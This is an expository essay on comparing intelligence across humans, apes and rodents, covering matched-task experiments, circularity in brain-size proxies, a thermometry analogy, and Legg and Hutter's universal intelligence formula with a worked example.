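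| Group | Physical tests correct | Social tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

If the children had been more intelligent in general, they should have led in both areas. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills, which develop early and let children learn everything else that people in their culture know. On this view, the much larger gap between adult humans and chimpanzees comes partly from years of learning from other people.

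The apes did well on the physical tests, so it is hard to argue that those tests were unfair to them. The social results are more doubtful. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that a human ran the tests for every group, so only the children were reading the behaviour of their own species. The children and apes had equal physical scores, but older children would surely have done better.

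Animals sometimes beat adult humans. Delius reported that pigeons are better than people at recognising rotated shapes, a common task in IQ tests. The best-known case is a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed five numerals scattered across a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 per cent of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80 per cent right and the students only about 40.

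The chimpanzee Ayumu had practised extensively on an easier version of the memory task without time pressure, while the students had not practised at all. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, trained two students on the task, and both then substantially outperformed Ayumu. The difference in training had made humans look worse than they were, so the earlier comparison is not evidence that chimpanzees have a better memory of this kind than people. But Cook and Wilson compared two trained students with one exceptional chimpanzee, so their result can't show which species would do better on average with the same practice.

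## Mice, rats and people on the same task

Unequal practice distorts comparisons with rodents even more than comparisons with chimpanzees, because researchers usually train rodents for weeks and people for less than an hour. A few groups have nevertheless given rodents and people nearly the same task. Most of them used rats, so their results apply to mice only indirectly.

### Finding the way

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, built a square maze from 100 removable floor panels, each 20 centimetres wide. Nine rats walked around the real maze. Eighteen people explored a virtual copy through a headset, with their size and speed set to match a rat's. The goal was hidden and stayed in the same place throughout. A rat that waited there for five seconds got chocolate milk, and a person got a gold star worth money. The researchers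 then removed panels to block the direct route. They used 25 layouts, with ten trials on each and a limit of 45 seconds per trial.

People reached the goal more often than rats overall and took more efficient routes. Rats did better in three layouts, most noticeably the second. With only nine rats, a small lead in a single layout could easily be luck, so this is weak evidence that some layouts favour rats.

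People and rats took similar routes. The correlation between where they spent their time was 0.67, and it rose as both became familiar with a layout. The researchers compared the routes with the choices of three learning programs. The best match for both species was a program that learns which places usually follow which, and uses this knowledge without planning a whole route. It fitted best on 70 per cent of human trials and 60 per cent of rat trials.

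Another program searched a map of the maze for the best route. In the first five trials on a new layout, it reached the goal more often than people did. Its higher score does not by itself show higher intelligence, and the same is true of the simulated player that found rules faster than monkeys.

### Recognising objects

People had a much larger lead in a test of object recognition. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (2023), Schnell, Leemans and colleagues trained 11 rats and 45 people to choose between two computer-drawn objects. The correct one had a concave body with three balls in a level row, and the wrong one had a convex body with the balls on a slant. The researchers then changed the objects' angle, size, position or lighting to see whether the subjects still recognised them.

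Rats have poor eyesight, so the researchers made the task harder for people. They showed each pair of objects for only three frames, to either side of the point where people were looking, and then covered it with a noise pattern. In an earlier study, people saw no more sharply than rats under such conditions. People still averaged 94 per cent correct on the tests, compared with 62 per cent for rats and 50 per cent expected from guessing.

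Part of this gap has little to do with recognition. Even in training, rats scored 78 per cent and people 93, which Schnell and colleagues think was probably because the rats were less motivated or more easily distracted. But the rats' score fell by about 16 points when the pictures changed and the people's didn't fall, so people were probably also better at recognising an object in a new form.

Rats and people also found different pictures difficult. The correlation between their scores across 287 pairs of pictures was 0.18, although the data were consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.60. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs with an artificial neural network, a program that analyses a picture in layers, from simple features to more complex ones. Rats got 65 per cent right on pairs that only the early layers could tell apart, and 56 per cent on pairs that only the late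 layers could. People did better on the second kind. Brightness partly explained which pairs the rats got right, but it made little difference to people.

The test may therefore lack measurement invariance. If people judged shape while rats partly judged brightness, the 32-point gap is not a difference in a single ability. People are better at the task, but the gap does not measure how much better they are at seeing shapes.

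### Rules and resemblance

Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, designed a task to reveal which strategy an animal uses. Pressing a lever brings a reward when signal A or signal B appears alone, but not when they appear together. With signals C and D, pressing the lever brings a reward only when both appear together. The rule in both problems is that a pair has the opposite result from its parts. An animal can solve them by using this rule or by learning each case separately.

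To tell the two apart, the researchers taught half the animals that the signals E and F each bring a reward, then presented E and F together for the first time. An animal that uses the rule should expect no reward from the pair, while one that relies on resemblance should expect a reward because each signal brought one on its own. The other half learned that E and F each bring nothing, so the predictions were reversed.

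Twenty-four rats worked for water and took the test on day 37. Forty-eight people pressed a space bar for points and finished in a single session. Both species mastered the original problems, but on the test 26 of the people followed the rule and none of the rats did. Enough of the other people relied on resemblance that the human average was still similar to the rats'. In a similar experiment, 16 of 25 people followed the rule and none of six pigeons did.

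Maes and colleagues don't conclude that rats can't use rules. The rats had seen only one problem of each kind, and the length of their practice may have affected their use of the rule. People also have far more experience with opposites. In an earlier study, even people who had mastered such problems relied on resemblance when they had to do something else at the same time.

Rats do seem to look for simpler rules. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (Bähner, Popov and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which rats chose between two levers. The correct choice could depend on a light, a sound, the side the lever was on, or what had happened on the previous trial. The rats typically followed one simple policy, such as pressing the lever under the dark lamp, for about 14 trials and then tried another. Once they found the right one,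 their performance usually jumped within a single trial. People also tested possible rules one at a time. The difference Maes and colleagues found may therefore be limited to more abstract rules, such as one relating a pair to its parts.

Looking for a rule can also make people do worse. *Rats outperformed humans on this learning task* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a 2014 experiment in which Ben Vermaercke and colleagues trained 16 rats and 24 people to tell target patterns of light and dark stripes from other patterns. The rats swam towards the pattern they chose, and the target led them to a platform. People saw a green triangle after a correct choice and a red one after a mistake. In one version of the task, the targets differed from the other patterns only in stripe spacing or only in stripe angle. On new patterns of this kind, rats and people did about equally well.

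In the other version, the targets differed in both spacing and angle, and no simple rule could identify them. The rats did as well as before, but the people did worse, and the rats outperformed them. An invented example shows why. Suppose each pattern has a score from 0 to 10 for spacing and another for angle, and a pattern is a target if its scores add up to more than 10. The training targets are (5, 8) and (8, 5), and the other training patterns are (2, 5) and (5, 2). Someone who decides that targets have a spacing above 5 will reject the new pattern (4, 7), although it is a target. Someone who looks for the most similar training pattern will match it to (5, 8) and classify it correctly.

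People tend to look for an explicit rule even when there is no simple one to find, whereas the rats relied on resemblance in both versions. Other primates may share this tendency. According to *Selective attention in rat visual category learning*, macaques and capuchins, like people, learn categories based on one feature faster than those based on two, while pigeons learn both at the same rate. Primates may have a separate mental system for finding rules, or they may be better at attending to one feature and ignoring the rest. Either ability would help when one feature matters but could hinder learning when two do.

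Jarrett suggests that people would probably have done better by following their instincts. If so, telling them to choose whichever pattern looked most familiar might have removed the rats' lead.

### Are mice worse than rats?

Results from rats apply to mice only if the two species perform similarly. For more than a century, the prevailing belief among researchers was that they don't. Sharlach sums up this belief in *May the Best Rodent Win* as "Rats are smart, and mice are dumb."

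Jaramillo and Zador (2014), in *Mice and rats achieve similar levels of performance*, tested this belief with ten animals of each species. Each animal poked its nose into a central hole, heard a short sound, and had to poke the left hole if the sound was low or the right hole if it was high. After every 300 trials the boundary between low and high moved without warning, so a 7-kilohertz sound that had counted as high now counted as low, or the reverse. The animal had to notice the change from its rewards and switch sides for that sound.

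Rats learned the basic task in an average of 9.8 sessions and mice in 18.1, though some mice were as fast as the average rat. One mouse never learned it, and one rat never reached the final stage. The rest ended up at a similar level, with mice slightly ahead, and both species needed about ten trials to adjust after the boundary moved.

The experiment shows that mice can handle a flexible decision task. It doesn't show that mice and rats are equally intelligent, because about nine animals per species are too few to rule out a modest difference in how fast they switch. The ranking also depends on the measure, since rats learned faster but did not perform better by the end. Jaramillo and Zador point out that most comparisons, including their own, use tasks designed for rats. The mice benefited greatly from an easy introductory stage that rats may not have needed, so some of the difference in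 learning speed may come from the training.

People beat rats at recognising objects, and mice matched rats at sorting sounds. Even a perfect tie between mice and rats on sounds would not show how mice compare with people, because mice might do much better or worse than rats at recognising objects.

### What equal conditions would mean

Mice and people can face the same stimuli and still be doing different tasks. In *Cereblon-related mild intellectual disability disrupts response inhibition and uniformity of group–individual strategies* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues played both species white noise that lasted either 2 or 10 seconds. Forty people reported which duration they had heard, in three sessions on one day, and averaged at least 97 per cent correct for each sound. Nine ordinary mice trained for 16 days, with 20 trials a day. The researchers kept the mice hungry, and a mouse could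 get condensed milk by putting its head into a food cup during or just after the long noise, but never with the short one.

The scores also mean different things. The researchers counted a mouse as correct on the long noise if it visited the cup at any point during the 10 seconds, and on the short noise if it stayed away for 2 seconds. A mouse that always went to the cup after 3 seconds would therefore score 100 per cent without telling the sounds apart. The mice's visits over the same 10-second period differed depending on which noise had started, which is better evidence that they could tell the sounds apart.

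People and ordinary mice both tended to respond between 2 and 5 seconds after the noise began. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a shared strategy of holding back. But the two sounds are identical for the first 2 seconds, so any animal that decides by duration has to wait at least that long, and the similar timing could come from the task as much as from similar thinking.

The table shows how training and rewards differed in four of these comparisons.

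| Task | Rodents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 250 test trials, for chocolate milk | 250 test trials, for money |
| Object recognition | About 100 daily sessions each, for sugar pellets | 30 to 45 minutes, for a 10-euro voucher |
| Pairs and their parts | 37 days, for water | One session, for points and either course credit or 4 euros |
| Duration of a noise | 16 days, for condensed milk | Three sessions in one day, with no reward for correct answers |

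Giving both species the same number of trials would be the simplest way to make conditions equal, but a suitable number is hard to find. The rats in the object experiment needed almost nine daily sessions to learn the first pair of pictures, so after 45 minutes they would still have been close to guessing. Researchers can instead train both species until they reach the same score, as Maes and colleagues did with pigeons and people in the early stages. This makes the starting point of the test fairer, but it leaves out how quickly each species learned, which many people would count as part of intelligence.

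Equal instruction is easier to arrange, because researchers can choose to tell people very little. In *Rats and humans differ in processing collinear visual features*, both species had to work out a visual task by trial and error. One of the four people included could not say afterwards what they had been judging, but still did better than chance and showed the same visual effect as the others. A result from one person is weak evidence, but it suggests that people's better grasp of the task doesn't explain every difference between them and rats.

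Motivation is harder to match. Jaramillo and Zador gave rats 24 microlitres of water per correct choice and mice 2 to 3, about the same relative to body weight. Scaling the reward this way is sensible for two thirsty rodents, but there is no equivalent for a thirsty rat and a student. Maes and colleagues took a point from the students after every 20 presses, to discourage constant pressing, and displayed a "best score" of 341 for them to beat. Nobody can say whether these measures made the students try as hard as the rats.

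Prior experience is the hardest thing to equalise. The people in these experiments had used computers and knew that psychologists set tasks with solutions, while the rats had spent their lives in cages. Whether this is unfair depends on what intelligence means. If it is the capacity to learn, schooling gives people an advantage that a fair test should remove. But if it is what an adult can do, removing the effects of schooling would exclude much of what the test was supposed to measure.

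Matching one condition can make another less equal. People who practised simple problems for 36 days, as the rats did, would have had as much training but would probably have been very bored. Researchers therefore have to choose which conditions to match, or vary them in turn, as Bitterman proposed.

### Comparing structure instead of rank

Some comparisons avoid part of this problem because they don't rank the species by score. Seiler, Cazzetta and colleagues (2026), in *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*, studied which sounds seem alike to each species. The sounds were one-second bursts of 3 to 11 clicks in irregular rhythms. In the study, 152 people rated how similar the sounds in each pair were, then learned by trial and error to sort the sounds into two groups. Eleven mice learned to poke a water port after sounds with many clicks and to stay away after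 sounds with few, when a poke brought a puff of air.

Mice cannot rate similarity, so the researchers worked it out from their behaviour:

similarity = 1 − difference in the probability of poking

If a mouse pokes after one sound 90 per cent of the time and after another 85 per cent of the time, the two sounds have a similarity of 0.95. If it pokes after a third sound only 20 per cent of the time, that sound's similarity to the first is 0.30. Doing this for every pair produces a map of how similar the sounds are. The researchers then correlated the human and mouse maps, using the 19 sounds for which they had enough data from both species.

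The mouse and human maps had important features in common. A correlation between them depends only on the pattern of similarities, so it stays the same if every similarity in one species is higher by a fixed amount or twice as spread out. The two species therefore don't need to share a unit, and a general difference in eagerness matters less than it would in a comparison of scores. Training could have created some of the resemblance, because the mice had learned to sort the sounds by number of clicks and the people had done the same in one of their tasks. But the mouse map also resembled the similarity ratings people gave before learning any sorting rule, which is better evidence that mice and people hear these sounds in a similar way.

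We can't infer from this result which species is more intelligent. Two people can have almost identical maps of musical notes even if only one of them can compose.

### Can the results be added up?

People did better in the maze and in object recognition, while rats did better on patterns that differed in two features. Counting these wins is not a sound way to rank the species, because the tasks are not a representative sample of anything. Researchers chose them because rodents can do them and because they wanted to study particular abilities. Ten more experiments like Vermaercke's could put rats ahead on the count without any change in either species. Since neither species did better on every task, an overall order depends on how much weight each task gets.

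A better argument for ranking people higher is that they use a wider range of strategies. In the experiment with pairs of signals, some people followed the rule and others relied on resemblance, while no rat followed the rule. If people can use both strategies and rats only one, people should be able to solve a wider range of problems, which is Macphail's standard for higher intelligence. But the rats may just have needed more examples. Maes and colleagues note that pigeons failed to learn the difference between "same" and "different" from a few examples but succeeded after many.

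This argument supports ranking the species, but it doesn't show how far apart they are. Rats scored 56 per cent on one set of objects and about 70 per cent on another, so even within a single task, how far humans lead depends on which pictures the researchers include.

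## Does the evidence assume that humans are smarter?

Humans have larger brains than mice, more cortical neurons, a more folded cortex and a higher EQ. This looks like strong evidence that humans are more intelligent, but it would be much weaker if researchers had chosen these measures because humans do well on them. The suspicion that they did leads to an argument with three premises:

1. Researchers accept a proxy for intelligence because it ranks humans first.
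2. They then cite the proxy as evidence that humans are the most intelligent species.
3. A result is not evidence if researchers would have rejected any measure that gave a different one.

If all three are true, the proxy provides no evidence that humans are more intelligent. Someone who tries ten bathroom scales and buys the one that reads 70 kilograms has not found out that they weigh 70 kilograms. The scale may still be accurate, and humans may still be the most intelligent species, but either claim would need other evidence.

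Trying many measures makes it easy to find one that ranks humans first. A measure that ranks 11 species at random has a 1 in 11 chance of putting humans at the top. A researcher who tries six such measures has a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one that puts humans first, and with ten the chance rises to 61 per cent. Real proxies for intelligence are not random, and most rise with brain size, but any long search has the same problem.

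### How researchers chose the proxies

The clearest support for the first premise comes from *The elephant brain in numbers*. The researchers begin by asking what explains the superior abilities of the human brain, so a measure on which humans are ordinary cannot be the answer. According to the introduction, EQ has been considered the best proxy for cognitive ability because it "singles out humans" as the species with by far the largest value. The researchers judge the other candidates in the same way. Brain mass, cortical mass and the folding index are all lower in humans than in several other species, while the cortex's share of brain mass is highest in humans, but only just. When the researchers find that humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, they count this in favour of that measure.

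In *Beyond Brain Size* (2018), Logan, Avin and colleagues write that many debates about brain evolution "have privileged measures where humans come out on top". Their examples include theories that link brain size to social life, culture or general intelligence, all of which put humans at the top. Barton and Barrett object that people sometimes validate brain measures by observing that humans have the largest brains for their size, the most neurons and supposedly the most intelligence.

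These are critics' descriptions of other people's reasons, and nobody has surveyed how common those reasons are. Jerison also had an independent argument for EQ: larger bodies need more brain tissue to run them. Many researchers have since turned against EQ even though few measures put humans further ahead, which would be surprising if all that mattered were ranking humans first. The first premise is probably true of some of the enthusiasm for EQ, and of the search for a measure on which elephants score below humans, but it isn't true of every proxy.

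### Checks that leave humans out

Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by testing a proxy for intelligence on other animals before they look at where humans fall. The encephalization quotient (EQ) does badly on such tests. For example, it ranks capuchins above gorillas, which is a problem whatever we believe about humans.

If a proxy passes, its ranking of humans is a real prediction. Whole-brain size passed among non-human primates, and humans have the largest brains of any primate, so it predicts that humans are the most intelligent primates. But it also predicts that elephants and sperm whales are more intelligent than humans. Anyone who accepts the first prediction and rejects the second needs a reason other than the expectation that humans rank first. Evidence that whale neurons are sparse could be such a reason, if sparse neurons also go with lower ability in other animals.

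The check also depends on how researchers measure behaviour. Logan and colleagues argue that many behavioural measures are themselves proxies that nobody has validated. To measure innovation, for example, researchers count published reports of a species eating new foods or finding food in new ways, and use the total to represent how flexibly its members behave. When Logan tried this for New Caledonian crows, which make tools, it was unclear whether using a familiar technique with a different material counted as new. Many of the "innovations" were new only to the people watching, because crows across the species' range did them all the time. Innovation was one of the five behaviours in the study that found a general factor across primate species, so that factor may partly reflect what human observers found surprising.

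Even so, humans can do worse than other animals on tests that humans designed. Gorillas did better than humans on McBride and Morton's reversal index, and pigeons beat people at recognising rotated shapes. If humans pass a test they could have failed, that is some evidence that they are smarter, even if humans designed the test.

### Human abilities as the standard

Barton and Barrett think the bias begins in the concepts psychologists use, before anyone designs a test. In what they call the "cognitivist gambit", psychologists take ideas from attempts to model human reasoning, such as planning and executive control (the ability to direct one's own behaviour), and describe them as computations that any brain might perform. The ideas then seem neutral between species. As evidence of bias, Barton and Barrett note that people ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether humans are wingless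 crows, and that biologists often call mental abilities higher or sophisticated but rarely write about "higher locomotion" or "sophisticated metabolism".

An animal's body can also affect its performance on tests that seem to measure only understanding. In an experiment that Barton and Barrett cite, Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of primate. The animals' ability to predict the outcome depended on how opposable their species' thumbs were, so a ranking based on these tricks would partly reflect the anatomy of their hands.

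This is a good reason to distrust particular tests, but a concept that came from studying one species can apply to others. Stephen Hales first measured blood pressure in horses, but humans have it too. Likewise, mice may have working memory even though psychologists first defined it in humans.

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes three ways researchers make humans the standard. They may choose tasks at which humans excel, value animals only for behaving like people, or define a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability counts. The third is more harmful if researchers also exaggerate what people can do, a combination Buckner calls "anthropofabulation".

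The main example is theory of mind, the ability to understand what others see, want or believe. When chimpanzees compete, they have some success at responding to what their rivals can see, but they mostly fail at tasks that require cooperation. Some researchers count the successes as a limited theory of mind. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics reserve the term for abstract reasoning about mental states that works across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people do not rely on such reasoning in most everyday dealings with each other.

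Assuming how well humans would do on a test, instead of testing them, can distort a comparison. Suppose people respond correctly to what others know in 75 per cent of situations and chimpanzees do so in 60 per cent, but everyone believes that people manage 95 per cent. A researcher who sets the standard for theory of mind at 90 per cent and tests only the chimpanzees will conclude that humans have theory of mind and chimpanzees lack it. Testing both species would show that neither meets the standard and that their scores differ by 15 percentage points.

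Buckner's remedy is the philosopher David Hume's principle that the same behaviour should be explained in the same way in humans and animals. Buckner adds that researchers should use criteria on which both can be tested fairly and try to give animals comparable experience. A 2007 review by Boesch found that nearly every comparison of theory of mind in chimpanzees and humans did not meet these standards. The studies compared captive chimpanzees with humans who were not captive, and the humans often had the advantage of familiar materials, a parent nearby or a partner of their own species.

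Buckner accepts that animals may still fail a fair criterion that humans meet. It is also hard to tell how common anthropofabulation is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critiques such as Buckner's rely on claims about what comparative psychologists believe and do, and a few quotations from sceptics can't establish those claims.

People can apply the same double standard to machines. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on more than 100 million games against itself. Its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000. Critics use comparisons like this to argue that such programs learn quite differently from people. Buckner (2021) replies in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that people also learn from many more examples than we commonly assume. His reply is more convincing for recognising objects, which people see from changing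 angles all day, than for Go.

### How thermometry escaped a similar circle

Barton and Barrett also object that nobody can measure intelligence directly, as one can measure the speed of a car, but the same is true of temperature. *Sensory Measurements* (Barwich and Chang, 2015) describes how scientists dealt with the problem. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check this, a scientist has to know the real temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

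The choice of liquid made a large difference. The table comes from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book about the history of temperature. Each row gives the readings of three thermometers at the same temperature. All three read 0 at the lower fixed point and 100 at the upper one.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
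| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

These five temperatures are in the same order on the thermometers, but the distances between them differ. On the mercury thermometer, the steps from the second row to the third and from the third to the fourth are equal. On the water thermometer, they are 21 and 31 degrees.

Scientists got out of the circle gradually, through a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. They start from a belief that may be wrong, use it to build something better, and then use that to correct the belief. People first trusted thermoscopes, devices that show only hotter and colder, because their readings roughly matched what people felt. They could then use thermoscopes to correct touch. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Scientists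 later used gas thermometers to correct mercury ones, and Lord Kelvin's theory of absolute temperature, from around 1850, to correct gas thermometers. According to the NYU notes, Chang compares this to wearing scratched glasses and seeing the scratches through the same glasses.

So researchers can start from the belief that humans are more intelligent than mice, or even that humans are the most intelligent species, as long as later findings can correct that belief.

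Scientists could correct their thermometers because they had several independent ways to measure temperature. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, and got −40.5 degrees. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that, and measurements based on the expansion of air agreed with the thermocouple. Scientists also compared methods for measuring very hot objects. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured how much pieces of clay shrank in the heat, while others timed how long an object took to cool or measured how much ice it melted. The other methods agreed reasonably well with each other but not with Wedgwood's, so scientists rejected his.

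Measures of intelligence agree much less. Humans score about 15 times as high as mice on EQ and have over 1,100 times as many cortical neurons. Like the mercury and water thermometers, these measures give the same order but very different distances between the things measured. They are also less independent than Pouillet's methods, because brain mass, folding and neuron numbers tend to rise together. Barwich and Chang see nothing wrong with building the general factor g from behavioural tests whose results correlate, but they call it highly problematic to treat g as *the* measure of intelligence.

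### Could intelligence be measured in the same way?

The psychologist Joel Michell doubts that mental abilities can ever be measured in equal units, as temperature is. He argues that moving from easy maths problems to moderate ones takes a different kind of knowledge than moving from moderate problems to hard ones. Michell concludes that the two steps can't be compared in size, so levels of the ability can only be ranked. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, replies that this treats mathematical ability as a collection of skills. A researcher could instead treat it as a single hidden cause of those skills, and then test whether such a cause exists.

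Charles Richter did something similar for earthquakes. Older scales had combined different effects, such as panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground. In 1935 Richter treated an earthquake's magnitude as whatever makes a certain instrument's needle swing further, after allowing for distance and other known influences. This led to testable predictions. Suppose one earthquake moves the needle 20 millimetres at a nearby station, and another at the same distance moves it 10. At a station further away, where both swings are smaller, the first earthquake's swing should still be twice as large as the second's. If it were four times as large, a single magnitude for each earthquake could not explain the results at both stations.

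A similar test is possible for abilities. If one student's odds of answering an easy question are three times another's, the ratio should be the same for a hard question. The rats in Schnell and colleagues' object-recognition study found different pictures hard than the people did, so their scores do not fit this pattern and cannot come from one shared ability alone. Larroulet Philippi reports that researchers who study people seldom develop theories precise enough for such tests.

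Researchers also might not let a measure correct their belief that humans are smarter. People who trusted thermometers gave up the idea that touch is always right, but few researchers concluded from pilot whales' high neuron count that these whales are more intelligent than people. Doubting the count was reasonable, but adding variables on which whales do badly protects the belief from correction unless the same variables improve predictions for other animals.

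### Science, language and technology

The case for human superiority may not need a proxy. Humans have language, science and spacecraft, which mice lack. Macphail exempted humans from his null hypothesis for a similar reason. The argument isn't circular, because anyone can see these differences without measuring a brain.

One objection is that humans chose the achievements on the list. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that people define success by what intelligence produces, such as technology, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. A species that valued endurance or energy efficiency would rank animals differently.

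This criticism is fair against the claim that humans are the most successful species, but weaker against the claim that they are more intelligent. Macphail's standard is the range of problems a species can solve, which is not defined in terms of humans or technology. Humans have solved the problems of living in deserts, tundra and remote islands by making clothes, shelters and boats. House mice have also spread across much of the world, but largely by living in the buildings and ships that people made.

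The other reply is that science and technology come from cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. No individual invented mathematics, and a person who grew up without other people would not invent much of it. Klotz puts our species' age at roughly 300,000 years and notes that farming took about 290,000 of them to appear. Nuclear weapons followed within another 10,000. Human brains cannot have improved nearly that fast, so a society's achievements are a poor measure of its members' intelligence.

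A simple model shows how large the effect of culture could be. Suppose each generation makes d discoveries of its own and keeps a fraction r of everything the previous generation knew. The amount known eventually settles at

K = d / (1 − r)

If a species keeps none of its knowledge from one generation to the next, K equals d, the discoveries of one generation. If it keeps 90 per cent, K is 10 times d, and if it keeps 99 per cent, K is 100 times d. One species could therefore know ten times as much as another equally inventive species only because it lost 1 per cent of its knowledge in each generation instead of 10 per cent.

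Group achievements can be misleading about individual intelligence in other animals too. Logan and colleagues discuss Imo, a Japanese macaque who began washing sweet potatoes and throwing grain into water to separate it from dirt. Both habits spread through her group. Imo may have been unusually inventive, or she may just have been in the right place at the right time. The spread of the habits shows that the monkeys learned from one another, but it doesn't show how intelligent any one of them was.

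Culture cannot explain the whole gap between humans and mice, though. Generations of mice have lived in human houses without learning to speak or count, whereas children pick up language from the people around them. Individual humans must therefore have some ability that mice lack or have much less of. It could be a general ability to solve problems, or mainly an ability to learn from others. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that learning from others was the special strength of young children. If that is the main difference, technology is good evidence that humans are better at acquiring culture, but weaker evidence that they are more intelligent in general.

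### A yardstick that does not favour humans

Klotz proposes judging species by how long they last, because this measure doesn't favour clever animals. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and single-celled cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion years. A 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and researchers have not found that intelligence helped.

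The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because it sets a group of related species against a single species. If the age of the wider group counts, humans and mice tie on this measure, because both are mammals, and mammals already lived alongside the dinosaurs.

A larger problem is that persistence doesn't measure intelligence. Cyanobacteria have no neurons and solve no problems in Macphail's sense, but they outlast every animal. Klotz does not claim that it does, and calls humans the most generally intelligent species by any reasonable measure. Klotz asks instead whether intelligence helps a species survive. Total biomass, which Klotz also considers, has the same limitation, since plants and bacteria have far more of it than animals. A measure of intelligence has to favour species that learn and solve problems well, and this is not a bias as long as any species could turn out to be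 one of them.

### What is circular and what is not

One useful test of any evidence is whether researchers would have kept the measure if humans had scored lower. People who valued EQ because it singles out humans would have dropped it, so they are reasoning in a circle when they use it to show that humans are superior. So is anyone who adjusts a formula until whales fall below people, or who defines theory of mind in a way that assumes humans succeed without testing them.

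Deaner and colleagues' finding that brain size predicts ability in non-human primates is not circular, because humans were not in the comparison. It is also not circular to observe that children learn language and mice do not. Comparisons on tests that humans designed are partly circular, and are more convincing when the designers have tried hard to give mice a chance to outperform humans.

The case for ranking humans above mice is therefore sound without the suspect proxies. Choosing measures that put humans first guarantees their rank, but it doesn't support any particular distance between the two species, so the mouse could be just behind or a thousand times lower.

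## A measure meant for every possible mind

One way to avoid choosing a measure because humans do well on it is to define intelligence without mentioning humans, brains or any particular task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most thorough attempt. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formula that can in principle score a mouse, a person and a computer program on one scale.

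### The formula

In this framework an agent is anything that acts. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. A player who always guesses one head will be right half the time. Chess and a maze with food at the end fit the same pattern.

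The formula adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total can't exceed 1, so that no environment counts for more just because its rewards are large.

K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a long random string has high complexity because almost no such string has a program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

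Equal weights are impossible when there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct, and the weights are meant to reward the same preference for simple patterns.

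Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Finding K would require trying every program from the shortest upwards, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, which later tests could approximate. Legg and Veness developed one approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but noted that building a practical test is not straightforward.

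Researchers can still rank some agents by reasoning about them. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher than both. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of ideal agent as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

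Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. They clearly did not pick the formula to put humans first. The formula also ignores brain size. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would get the same score as the person, with no bonus for its smaller brain.

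### Two agents in three environments

Here is an invented example with only three environments, each with two buttons. The first rewards an agent for always pressing the left button, and the second for alternating between the buttons. The third rewards it for pressing left on prime-numbered turns (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and right on the rest. Real programs would be much longer than these.

| Environment | Length of program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
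|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Primes | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.29, and Agent B scores about 0.24. B is far better at the primes, but that environment has only an eighth of the first one's weight.

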